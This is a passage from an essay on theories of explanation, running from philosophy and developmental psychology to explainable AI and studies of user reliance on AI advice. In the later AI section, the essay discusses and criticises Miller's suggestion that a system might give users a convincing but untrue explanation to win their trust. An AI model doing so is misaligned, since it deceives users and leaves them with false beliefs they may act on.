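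An explainer who is more certain of the overlap should keep trying for longer. If the engineer knew that they shared exactly one idea, each failure would raise her chance of finding it on the next attempt, from one in five to one in four and so on. Truong and colleagues recognise this, but their stopping rule doesn't handle it well, because it compares the cost of the next attempt only with that attempt's expected benefit. By their rule she should not even start, because her first attempt has an expected benefit of 2 and a cost of 3. Yet if she continued until she found the shared idea, she would need three attempts on average, at a cost of 9, for a benefit of 10.

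When an explanation fails, the listener can reject what the explainer says or accept it on trust. If the councillor trusts the engineer, he can close whichever bridges she tells him to, but he still can't judge a new bridge himself. Truong and colleagues argue that people may always have to trust AI systems in this way, partly because the search takes longer as the explainer's knowledge grows and its overlap with the listener's stays the same.

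This conclusion goes further than the model supports. Truong and colleagues are right that a fully linked network is the most favourable case for the explainer as far as the links go, but their explainer picks ideas at random. A real engineer would probably try the swing first, since nearly everyone has pushed one. Hilton's model of conversation is largely about how speakers make such choices. The network model also assumes that the listener will accept any path from a shared idea, however long. It therefore leaves out the difficulty that Zagzebski and Hills have in mind. Even after the engineer mentions the swing, the councillor still has to see what it has in common with a bridge.

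### Building an explanation together

The councillor in this model can't interrupt. If he could ask, "Is it like pushing a swing?", the search would end. Katharina Rohlfing of Paderborn University and others have proposed that explainer and explainee build an explanation together over several turns, a process they call co-construction. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) adopts this view for explainable AI (XAI). Co-construction revises the social account. Its proponents accept that explaining is social but think that earlier work left out most of the interaction.

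One complaint is that researchers have given the explainee too passive a role. They have often treated an explanation of an AI system as complete once it accurately describes how the system works, as if people would understand any description they were given.

Researchers who do consider the explainee tend to take a narrow view of the interaction. They classify people beforehand, for example by expertise or personality, and fit the explanation to the type. But the explainee's understanding and question can both change during the conversation. Suppose a program advises a woman looking for work to take an unusual training course. She may want the reasons so that she can challenge them, or she may want to know what to do next. Once she has heard about jobs in health care, she may have a question she couldn't have asked at the start.

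In co-construction, the explainer keeps revising a guess about what the explainee understands. She compares this guess with what she wants the explainee to understand and helps with what is missing. Her aim may also change if the explainee turns out to need something else. Proponents call the checking "monitoring" and the help "scaffolding", a term from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond their ability. The explainee contributes by asking questions, finishing a sentence or looking blank.

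Finally, Buschmeier and colleagues complain that researchers measure understanding too crudely, as though people either had it or didn't. They distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something, and say that each can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". It uses a loop, a set of instructions that the computer repeats as long as some condition holds, and a counter that goes down by one in each verse.

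| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knows that the instructions repeat while the counter is above zero | Sees that the loop itself lowers the counter, and notices that the program will print "1 bottles" |
| Enabledness | Can make the song start at 77 | Can rearrange the program to correct "1 bottles" |

A student could pass a test on any one of these and fail one on another. Buschmeier and colleagues consider the difference between knowledge and understanding marginal at best, but much of it reappears in their table under other names. The councillor has shallow comprehension of the collapse, but he needs deep comprehension and some enabledness to assess the other bridges.

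Some evidence suggests that monitoring matters. Clark and Krych found that pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all during a joint task made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But that task did not involve explaining, and proponents of co-construction acknowledge that they know little about which kinds of scaffolding work in explanatory conversations.

Buschmeier and colleagues also seem to go too far in claiming that everyday explanations, unlike scientific ones, are always interactive. A notice on a shop door saying that the shop is closed because of a burst pipe explains the closure without any interaction. Greco mentions history lectures and biology courses without laboratory work as ordinary ways of teaching for understanding, and many of those involve little conversation. Co-construction is more convincing as an account of how people explain difficult things well than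 as a definition of explaining.

### Whose model does the explainer need?

In an exchange on an online forum, one contributor wrote that explaining is nothing but tracing how the concepts in one's own mind are connected. Another, who helped students in a computer lab, disagreed. When a student had a problem, the helper tried to work out what information the student was missing and supplied it. The helper added that the same article about Bayes' theorem had struck one reader as a model of clarity and another as tedious and confusing. The first contributor conceded the point and now said that explaining means starting from one's own model and then finding where it can connect to the listener's.

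In a related exchange, another participant thought that a skilful explainer needs to know fairly accurately what concepts the listener has. The reply was that an explainer who doesn't know this could teach her own concepts from the beginning. On this view, people rarely do so because their knowledge of the subject isn't well connected to the rest of their knowledge.

Both diagnoses are plausible, and the bridge example can illustrate each. An engineer who learned about resonance only as a set of equations may never have connected it with swings, even though she has pushed many of them. She would struggle to explain the collapse to the councillor even if she knew exactly what he or she was thinking. Truong and colleagues' simplest model excludes her case, because it links all of an explainer's ideas to one another. People who discover that they can't explain how a zip works seem to have a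 similar problem. Another engineer may have made the connection long ago but assume that everybody knows what damping is. Her mistake is closer to that of the people who tapped out tunes and expected listeners to recognise them.

The two engineers need different help. The one who knows only the equations might discover the gap by practising her explanation alone. The one who takes damping for granted probably won't notice a problem, however long she practises alone, until the councillor asks her what the word means.

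## Can there be explanation without an audience, and which form came first?

An engineer may learn something by rehearsing her account of a bridge collapse in an empty office. Whether she is explaining the collapse depends on what an explanation is. Some philosophers understand explanations in terms of speakers and the questions they answer. Others think the collapse has an explanation even if nobody ever works it out.

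### Speakers and questions

Achinstein regards explaining as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like promising or apologising. The explainer must utter words intended to make something understandable. The intention is what counts, so a teacher can explain photosynthesis to a class that doesn't understand the explanation. According to *Dimensions of explanation* (Hochstein, 2023), Achinstein takes this to be the basic sense of "explain" and thinks the other senses can be understood by reference to it.

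Achinstein's condition doesn't mention a second person. Ruth meets it if she mutters to herself about power cuts in order to make sense of the thawed food.

For Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can ask different questions in different contexts. The context has to supply three things:

> Why-question = (topic, contrast class, relevance relation)

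Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The topic is that the light is on. The contrast class is the topic together with its alternatives, or foils, in this case the light being off. The relevance relation is the kind of reason the father wants. If the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, he is probably being cheeky, because his father wants to know whether they are expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit that bypasses the switch, the same reply is the right answer, because the relevance relation has changed while the topic and contrast class have not.

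Once the context has fixed the question, van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose a university rejects Janet. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but the university admits a smaller share of women overall because women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. If Janet applied to one of those departments, her choice of department accounts for her poor chances and makes the answer "because she is a woman" irrelevant.

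So context matters a great deal in this theory, but it doesn't determine everything. Van Fraassen's best-known example makes its role look larger than it is. Philosophers usually say that the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, although one can calculate either from the other. In van Fraassen's story, a nobleman builds a tower to mark the spot where he killed his lover, and makes it tall enough for its shadow to reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow seems to explain the tower's height, but the nobleman built the tower that tall because he wanted a long shadow, and his wish came before both. Van Fraassen himself says that the relevant factor has become a person's desires. The causes still run in one direction, and the context determines which of them someone is asking about.

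According to Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), Wesley Salmon thought that a theory framed entirely in terms of people and their purposes would leave out objective relevance. One of van Fraassen's own remarks lends this some support. If someone asks what events led to the warping of a metal conductor, he counts even a witch's spell as the right kind of answer. He rejects bad answers only at a later stage, by evaluating them against theories that the people in the conversation accept. If they all believe in witchcraft, the spell might pass. The theory would then describe what those people could reasonably accept as an explanation, rather than what warped the metal.

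Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, argues that philosophers should put communication first, because they can't say which facts explain something until they know what the audience wants to understand. Her example is vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for others that have not fed when they have fed well themselves. Suppose two biologists ask why the bats share selectively rather than not at all. One is interested in natural selection, and her answer is that sharing benefits the bat that shares, because an unfed bat is very likely to starve and others will share with it in return. The other wants to know how the habit passes down the generations, and his answer might be that bats inherit it genetically or that they learn it from parents who share. The two questions have the same topic and the same foil, but neither biologist would accept the other's answer.

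Lewis could reply that both answers are parts of one long causal history. Potochnik thinks combining them would make the explanation worse for both biologists, and even mistaken. Details about genes would suggest to the first biologist that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats acquire the habit, which it doesn't. This seems the weakest step in her argument, because an author could avoid misleading the first biologist by including both sets of details and saying that one doesn't depend on the other, though the extra detail might bore her.

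Potochnik also points out that a being who knew every fact and law, and could calculate everything that follows, would have no use for explanations. People need them because their minds are limited, which is a good reason to think that explanations exist for the sake of minds. But a scientist working alone has a limited mind too, and Potochnik's audience is whoever is looking for the explanation. *What Is Scientific Misunderstanding?* (Petkov and Yu, 2023) describes someone in this position as playing both parts in a dialogue, offering explanations to herself and then judging them. If playing both parts is enough, the engineer in the empty office is explaining by van Fraassen's and Potochnik's standards as well as Achinstein's.

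### Explanations that nobody gives

Hempel wanted a theory of explanation that didn't depend on people. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues recount some of his reasons in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*. Newton's law of gravitation explained things when it was still unfamiliar, so explaining can't consist in making things feel familiar. Historians explain the actions of paranoid people whom hardly anyone can empathise with, so explaining can't consist in empathy either.

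Hempel and Paul Oppenheim also posed a dilemma, described in Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), *Explanation classification depends on understanding*. If understanding is a feeling, it has no place in a theory of science. If it is something objective, it amounts to knowing the argument that derives the event from laws, so requiring it adds nothing. The dilemma leaves out the ability to answer new questions, which is not a feeling and which someone who can recite the derivation may still lack. Hempel also did not remove people from his account entirely. He defined probabilistic explanations relative to what scientists knew at the time, and the philosopher Alberto Coffa objected that this made explanation depend on belief.

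Michael Strevens and Carl Craver separate explanation from communication more sharply. For Strevens, a set of causal facts explains an event, and people try to convey some of those facts when they speak. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) calls such facts ontic explanations, meaning that they are part of the world rather than of anyone's description of it.

Craver starts from the different ways people use the word "explain". His example is the action potential, the electrical pulse with which a nerve cell signals. We can say that a lecturer called Jon explains it, that a set of equations does, or, a little awkwardly, that Jon's mental picture does. We can also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. A lecture needs a speaker and an audience, equations need people who can use them, and a mental picture needs a thinker,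 but the ions would produce the pulse even if there were no scientists. Craver notes that it sounds wrong to say "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential", which suggests that the verb has more than one meaning. It also sounds natural to say that some phenomena have explanations that nobody has discovered or ever will.

On this view, both the social account and the internal account are wrong about where explanation is found. The power cut and the loose door already explained Ruth's thawed food on Saturday night, when she was away and hadn't thought about it. Her reasoning on Sunday and her call to Omar both concerned an explanation that already existed without her.

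Craver's stronger argument is that whether an explanation is good depends on the thing being explained, not just on the audience. Suppose Jon teaches that tiny black holes inside the cell produce the action potential. His lecture may be clear, and his students may follow it and repeat it in the exam, but to say what is wrong with it, we have to look at the cell. It also isn't enough for an explanation to be true and help us predict things. A crowd that hears the national anthem can predict that the ball game is about to start, but the anthem doesn't cause the game to start.

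This establishes that explanations have to match the facts, but not that the facts are themselves explanations, just as a portrait's need to resemble its sitter doesn't make the sitter a portrait. Hochstein quotes William Bechtel's complaint that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". Physicists find it hard to explain why water turns to steam, and their models work only on the assumption that the pot is infinitely large. Pointing at a boiling pot would not help them, although it contains everything responsible for the boiling. Hochstein concludes that a scientific explanation always has a communicative, a representational and a worldly side, and that Craver has mistaken three sides of one thing for separate things.

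In *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, Bokulich (2016) moves further from Craver by arguing that even what we explain is, in the first instance, a representation of the event and not the event itself. Potochnik's example of bats shows why someone might think so. If we describe the bats as sharing food, we need an evolutionary explanation, but if we describe the same behaviour as regurgitating blood, we need to know about their stomachs.

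The argument from ordinary speech is weaker than the one about standards. Craver remarks that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity of the English word, because it contains the idea of making something clear. This suggests that the ambiguity is a fact about the English word rather than about explanation. Fensholt specifically criticizes this part of Craver's case in *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*.

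### What people will call an explanation

Philosophers on several sides have relied on their own intuitions about what counts as an explanation. Some say a computer simulation of the whole nervous system would explain how that system works, even if the simulation were too complicated for anyone to follow. Braverman and colleagues tested whether other people share these intuitions.

They recruited 297 people online and gave each three short stories about scientists investigating the origin of life, colour experiences or bursts of gamma rays. Each story described a text or simulation, whether its account was true, and who, if anyone, could make sense of it. Participants rated how far they agreed that the text or simulation was an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The researchers dropped repeat participants and answers from people who had misread a story, then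 separated those who had taken at least five university science courses from the rest.

| What the story said about the account | Five or more science courses | Fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists understand it, and it is true | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Scientists understand it, and it may be true | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Scientists understood it, but it proved false | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Only beings with better memory and attention could understand it | 0.29 | 0.35 |
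| Only beings who think in extra dimensions could understand it | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| A text too complex for anyone | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| A simulation too complex for anyone | −0.37 | −0.61 |
| A text about things nobody could conceive of | −1.10 | −0.86 |

People with less science training gave clearly lower ratings to accounts that nobody could understand. Those with more training showed the same tendency, but they rated only the text about inconceivable things reliably lower than the true and understandable account. People with less training also gave lower ratings to accounts that only superior beings could understand, while those with more training did not reliably do so.

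In one of the stories, a little-known scientist works out how the brain produces colour experiences and posts his calculations on a web page that hardly anyone visits. He understands the process, and any specialist who studied the page would too. Participants tended to accept accounts of this kind as explanations, even though the story mentions no reader who has understood one. They seem to have required that someone could understand the account, and the person who thought of it may have been enough to meet that requirement.

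The evidence on accuracy is less clear. Participants with more training did not rate false accounts reliably lower than true ones, and Braverman and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that scientists don't require explanations to be accurate. But the average ratings were 0.09 for false accounts and 0.77 for true ones, based on only 22 and 26 answers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The larger group of participants with less training did rate false accounts lower. The more trained participants were also not necessarily scientists, since five science courses were enough to put them in that group.

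The word "necessary" in the paper's title also seems too strong. Even the least popular account met with only mild disagreement, averaging −1.1 on a scale that went down to −3.

*Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (Waskan, Harmon and Horne, 2014) did include scientists among its participants, and reached a stricter conclusion. According to Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, both laypeople and scientists were more willing to call a model an explanation if someone had actually understood it than if someone only could have. But in some of the stories participants read, the scientist understood the model by finding broad patterns in it. Participants might have been responding to those patterns, and taken his understanding as a sign that they were there.

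Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo tried to rule this out with a known quirk of judgment. If a businessman goes ahead with a plan knowing that it will harm the environment, people say he harmed it intentionally, but if he knows the plan will help the environment, they tend not to say he helped it intentionally. They are also readier to say that he knew about the harm than that he knew about the benefit. Because this pattern appears when people judge mental states, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used it as a test. They found it in judgments about whether someone had understood a side effect and whether someone had explained one. When they told participants how well the speaker and the audience understood, the pattern disappeared from judgments about explaining. This suggests that people decide whether something was an explanation partly by deciding whether anyone understood.

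Such experiments can correct a philosopher who claims that everyone would call an incomprehensible simulation an explanation, but they can't refute Craver's main view. He says that people's judgments are not evidence about when we ought to accept an explanation, because people often accept ones they should reject. That is a fair defence of his argument about standards, but it is hard to reconcile with his appeal to what sounds natural in English. Even if English speakers turned out to reserve the word "explanation" for things somebody can understand, the power cut would still have thawed Ruth's food, and we would just need another word for its role in the thawing.

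### Did explaining begin as arguing?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to produce reasons to persuade others and justify themselves, and the ability to assess reasons to avoid being persuaded too easily. Busch, Willard and Legare, in *Explanation scaffolds causal learning and problem solving in childhood*, draw on this theory to suggest that explaining, too, probably evolved for use within a group rather than for explaining things to oneself.

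Proponents of the view that reasoning evolved for argument cite some evidence that people reason well in groups. Discussion with peers improves adults' performance on logic problems in different cultures. Adults and ten-year-olds are both more likely to solve such problems in groups, and people who hear a valid argument against their answer are more likely to change it. These findings fit the view, but groups also do better at many tasks because they contain more people, any of whom may spot the answer. Present performance is also at best indirect evidence about evolution.

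A larger gap between Mercier and Sperber's theory and the conclusion about explaining is that a reason for believing a claim is different from a cause of an event. Ruth's flashing oven clock is an excellent reason to believe that there was a power cut, and she would mention it if Omar doubted her. But the power cut caused the flashing, not the other way around. People could have evolved to trade reasons for belief while having an older, separate interest in causes.

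Explaining and justifying overlap when people account for their own behaviour. Someone who tells his neighbours that he took the last of the firewood because his child was ill is giving a cause of his action and also defending it. Mercier and Sperber's theory is most plausible for explanations like this one. It does less to explain why someone would wonder, alone, what makes the tide come in.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes that people have a drive to find causes, much as they have drives for food and sex. A puzzling event is uncomfortable, and finding an explanation is satisfying. She compares this satisfaction to orgasm, which rewards people for having sex, and so tends to lead to children whether or not people want them. The pleasure of explaining would similarly reward people for building an accurate picture of what causes what. Such a drive needs no audience. Her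 account also allows for the feelings that Hempel wanted to keep out of the theory of explanation. These feelings don't prove that an explanation is correct, since people can be satisfied by a wrong one, just as they can have sex without conceiving.

Studies of young children give Gopnik's proposal some support. Busch and colleagues report that preschoolers are especially likely to offer explanations when something contradicts what they already know, such as a person turning down their favourite food. These explanations tend to refer to hidden causes. Children as young as two or three explain things in everyday conversation, typically to make sense of an event and not just to change someone's behaviour. But a child in a conversation has a listener, so these studies can't show what she would do without one.

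### Before children can ask why

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that the more advanced forms of human thinking appear first between a child and other people, and only later within the child. A parent helps a toddler with a puzzle by asking where the corner piece goes. Later the child asks the question aloud while working alone, and eventually she only thinks it. If explaining develops this way, explaining to oneself is a conversation the child has learned to hold alone. Petkov and Yu describe self-explanation in much the same way.

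Busch and colleagues describe a museum study by Willard and others in which researchers encouraged some parents visiting a gear exhibit to ask their children for explanations. Those children talked more about how things worked and spent longer turning the gears. Afterwards, the children tried to build a machine from gears they hadn't seen before. In preliminary results, those whose parents had asked more questions kept at it longer. Perhaps they had begun to ask themselves the questions their parents had asked. But the parents who asked more questions also left more of the repairs to their children, and may have done so for years, so the children may have been used to managing by themselves.

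Vygotsky's sequence is harder to find in infants. In experiments published in 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds events that seemed to break the laws of physics, such as a ball rolling through a solid wall or a toy car going over the edge of a shelf without falling. The infants were then more interested in that object than in a new toy, and they learned a new fact about it, such as what sound it made, more readily than infants who had seen it behave normally. Infants who had seen the ball pass through the wall tended to bang it, as if to find out whether it was solid, while those who had seen the car float tended to drop it.

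Infants of this age can't ask why, and nobody had asked them, so they can hardly have been repeating a conversation in their heads. But banging a ball isn't explaining, since an infant could be checking whether the strange event will happen again without any idea of what might have caused it. The experiment supports a drive like the one Gopnik describes only in the sense that surprise leads infants to look for relevant information before they have language. Vygotsky could accept this, since he never claimed that infants learn curiosity from conversation. His claim applies more naturally to a three-year-old putting a cause into words.

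If that is right, the search for causes comes first in a child's life, and explaining in words begins with other people. Neither fact would tell us what explaining is for in adults. Biologists think that feathers evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth or display, but a swallow's wing feathers are now mainly for flying. Similarly, even if the ability to give reasons spread because it helped people win arguments, it would still help a student who explains a page about the heart to herself. And an adult's explanation to her landlord is social, even though an infant's interest in a floating car is private.

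How an ability evolved can still suggest what to look for in how it works now. If people evolved to give reasons in order to persuade, they might give one-sided explanations even when there is nobody to persuade. In Kuhn and Katz's study, children became worse at drawing conclusions from evidence after explaining their own predictions. This result fits that expectation, but it also fits Williams and Lombrozo's idea that explainers look for broad patterns and hold on to the ones they find, without any aim to persuade. To separate the two accounts, researchers could ask children to explain someone else's predictions. The children should become more even-handed if they had been defending their own predictions, but not if they had been holding on to patterns.

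## How should an AI system explain itself to people?

Miller thinks that people who build explainable AI have mostly relied on their own idea of a good explanation. He describes this as "the inmates running the asylum", because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful. On the social account, designers should start with the listener, so a system should find out what the user is comparing the outcome with, mention only a few causes, keep track of what the user already knows, and answer further questions.

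Users often leave the comparison out of their question. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both. A system can ask which comparison the user has in mind. Where that isn't practical, Miller suggests guessing from the user's gaze or gestures, or comparing with the normal case. A program that diagnoses glaucoma, for instance, could compare the patient with typical people who don't have the disease.

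Mentioning only a few causes saves the user time, and extra information can distort the user's judgment. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme, rising for the David who studied 3 hours and falling for the one who studied 31. The effect disappeared in a later study, in which the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. People seem to assume that whatever someone chooses to tell them is relevant, so Miller warns that showing users a long chain of causes may lead them to give the important ones less weight.

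A short answer suits a user with one question better than a user who wants to know how the system works. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. People understood the recommender most accurately when the explanations were both accurate and complete, though these took more effort to follow.

A system needs some model of the user to track what they know. In the early 1990s, Cawsey built a program called EDGE that recorded what its users knew about a topic and how expert they were. It updated this record by asking them questions and by drawing conclusions from their requests for clarification. Miller expects that users will need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, and that a system that explains every decision unprompted will become distracting.

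Users can challenge an answer by asking further questions, and the system can ask questions too. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposes that an explainer should finish by examining the explainee with questions she can't answer just by repeating what she has heard. He adds a stopping rule, because otherwise the explainee could keep asking for explanations forever. Proponents of co-construction would say that the user's goal may also change during the exchange. Chatbots have made it easy to ask follow-up questions, but checking how the user understood an answer is still harder than giving one.

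### Why a spider and not a beetle?

Miller illustrates his advice with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders. It uses a simplified table of features:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
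| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why the program has labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. The user has supplied the foil, the beetle, so the program doesn't need to look for it. The program also mentions just one cause, although spiders and beetles differ in four of the table's five columns. The foil rules out only the stinger, which neither animal has. A real program would need a further rule to choose legs over wings, such as picking whatever the user can see most easily in the picture.

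The answer changes with a different foil. The number of legs can't explain why a picture shows a fly rather than a beetle, because both have six. The only difference in the table is that flies have five eyes and beetles have two.

The user then asks why the program concluded that the animal had eight legs instead of six. The program answers that it counted them, and highlights each one on the picture. The question introduces a new foil and challenges a claim in the previous answer. The program doesn't explain the difference between spiders and beetles again, because it uses the simplest kind of tracking, a record of what it has already said.

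Next, the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. It answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data carried the label "spider". This is a good answer, even though Miller reports that people find statistics unsatisfying without a cause. The user wants to know where the program's belief came from, and the labels in the training data caused it. Similarly, saying that all the balls in a bag are red doesn't explain why a particular ball is red, but it does explain why a red ball came out of the bag.

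Finally, the user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the program didn't choose that. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods. The answer is true and short, but someone who brings up an octopus may not know what an arthropod is. A program with a better model of its user would have allowed for this and added that octopuses aren't arthropods.

Miller calls the dialogue idealised, and it assumes that the program really counts legs. An explanation can suit the listener without accurately describing the model.

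Language models have made it possible to build such systems. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) describes one for students on online courses. A first model uses a student's first five weeks of activity to predict whether she will pass. Standard tools then estimate which of 45 features of her behaviour affected the prediction most, and a language model selects among those features, following instructions taken from a theory of explanation. One version, based on Hilton and Slugoski's abnormal conditions model, instructs the language model to prefer causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control. A final prompt based partly on Grice's maxims turns the result into brief advice.

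The researchers showed 114 university students explanations from the new system alongside explanations from conventional tools, and told them that the explanations were about their own performance. The students preferred the new ones about 90 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that people like explanations designed on social principles, but it doesn't show that the advice would help the students pass or that they would notice a wrong prediction.

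### The convincing explanation and the true one

An explainer who adapts to the listener learns what the listener will accept, and can use this to persuade as well as to inform. Miller writes that if an explanation is meant to make people trust a system, persuading them that its decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving the true cause. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better if we want someone to "act in some positive way". The explanation then serves to win the user's trust, although she wants to understand the decision.

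For systems with this purpose, he suggests weighting simplicity, generality and agreement with the user's existing beliefs at least as heavily as likelihood. Suppose a medical program recommends a drug because of a pattern in a patient's blood tests. The patient believes her illness runs in the family, so the program cites her family history instead, and she takes the drug and gets better. The explanation has worked, but what she has learned is false, so she can't answer new questions correctly. She may, for example, urge her brother to take the drug too.

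A designer can avoid the problem as in Harding and colleagues' model, by allowing only true explanations and then choosing the one that suits the user best. Miller also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification shows that the decision is good, but doesn't necessarily report how the system reached it. Many users would probably mistake a justification for an explanation unless someone told them the difference.

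A merely convincing explanation from an AI system would do less damage if users were as suspicious of the system as they are of someone with a stake in the matter. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which people read an account of a car accident, either from a bystander or from one of the drivers. They later remembered some of the bystander's false assumptions as facts, but not the driver's, presumably because they allowed for his interest in the matter.

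Experiments with AI advice suggest that users are often less careful than this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was so much more accurate than the people that copying it would have been their best strategy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. They also offered a bonus that participants on the review tasks couldn't earn by always following the AI.

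Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw only the recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88 per cent. The explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

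This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's choice tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did better with explanations when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see for themselves. Explanations written by a person were no more effective than automatic ones, but people did find them useful. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent found the AI's help useful when it came with human-written explanations that gave both sides in doubtful cases, compared with 57 per cent when it came with only a confidence figure.

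Language models produce explanations that read much better than highlighted words. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined how these explanations affect people who use a model to answer factual questions. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud as they used a model, then tested the features that had seemed to influence them. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Sources also increased reliance on correct answers, but less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

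People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. So explanations can help people catch mistakes, but in this study they did so when they had visible flaws. This is worrying if newer models are more consistent even when they are mistaken, because users will have fewer warning signs. A source is different because the user can check it without trusting the model. The explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct, which need not be why the model produced it, so they were justifications in Miller's sense.

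### Leaving the user something to work out

In these experiments, the system explains its result and the user decides whether to accept it. The internal account suggests a different aim, which is to help users learn. If people learn mainly by working things out, a system designed for that aim should leave some of the reasoning to its users.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this with decisions about food. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first question measured what participants already knew, some participants got help with the second, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact. The help came from a simulated assistant that was always right, although the researchers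 told participants that it was sometimes wrong.

In the first experiment, with 251 people, the assistant recommended a meal and explained why. This improved people's choices at the time, but afterwards they knew no more than people who had only been told whether their own answers were right. In the second, with 268 people, participants chose a meal before they saw the recommendation and explanation, and could then change their minds. They again chose better but did not learn. In the third, with 221 people, the assistant gave the explanation without the recommendation. Participants chose better and also learned, and a repeat with 300 people gave the same result.

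Someone who reads only that avocados are high in fat still has to look for the avocado. That small step seems to have been enough for people to learn. Gajos and Mamykina mention a similar finding about navigation. People who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also had arrows showing them when to turn, and learned more about the area.

A system can also turn its explanation into a question. Suppose someone argues that burglaries rose after a new bus route opened, so the bus must have brought the burglars. The system could explain that one event can follow another without being caused by it, or it could ask whether the burglaries could have risen without the bus. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches in a study of 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. People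 who received questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who received explanations or no help. The system in this study was always right too, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions protect people from a system's mistakes. A leading question based on a wrong answer could still mislead them.

In the largest test of this idea, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics lessons at a secondary school in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, which would give them answers. Others used a version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The rest had only their books and notes. All then sat an exam without help.

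| Compared with pupils who had no chatbot | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gave answers | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | about the same |

Pupils who could get answers from the chatbot did well only while they had it. Hints prevented most of the harm, but pupils who got them did no better in the exam than those who used books and notes. We can't attribute the whole difference between the two chatbots to the hints, because the one that gave hints also had correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes in its instructions, while the other often got the problems wrong.

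*Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) argues that designers should treat explanations of AI as material to learn from, and accept that the most instructive explanations may not be the ones people find most satisfying. An AI system could prompt users to reflect, or let them test it with their own examples. But the paper also notes that explaining can hinder learning when the material contains misleading patterns. Williams and colleagues' vehicle experiment is an example of this. AI models often pick up accidental patterns from their data, and a user who tries hard to explain a model's output might become more attached to one of them.

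### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Several years after his survey, Miller (2023) proposed a change of direction in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He asks the reader to imagine two friends who are good at difficult decisions. Bluster always says what he would do and why, even when he isn't sure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. At a talk, only three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster. Miller thinks most explainable AI behaves like Bluster.

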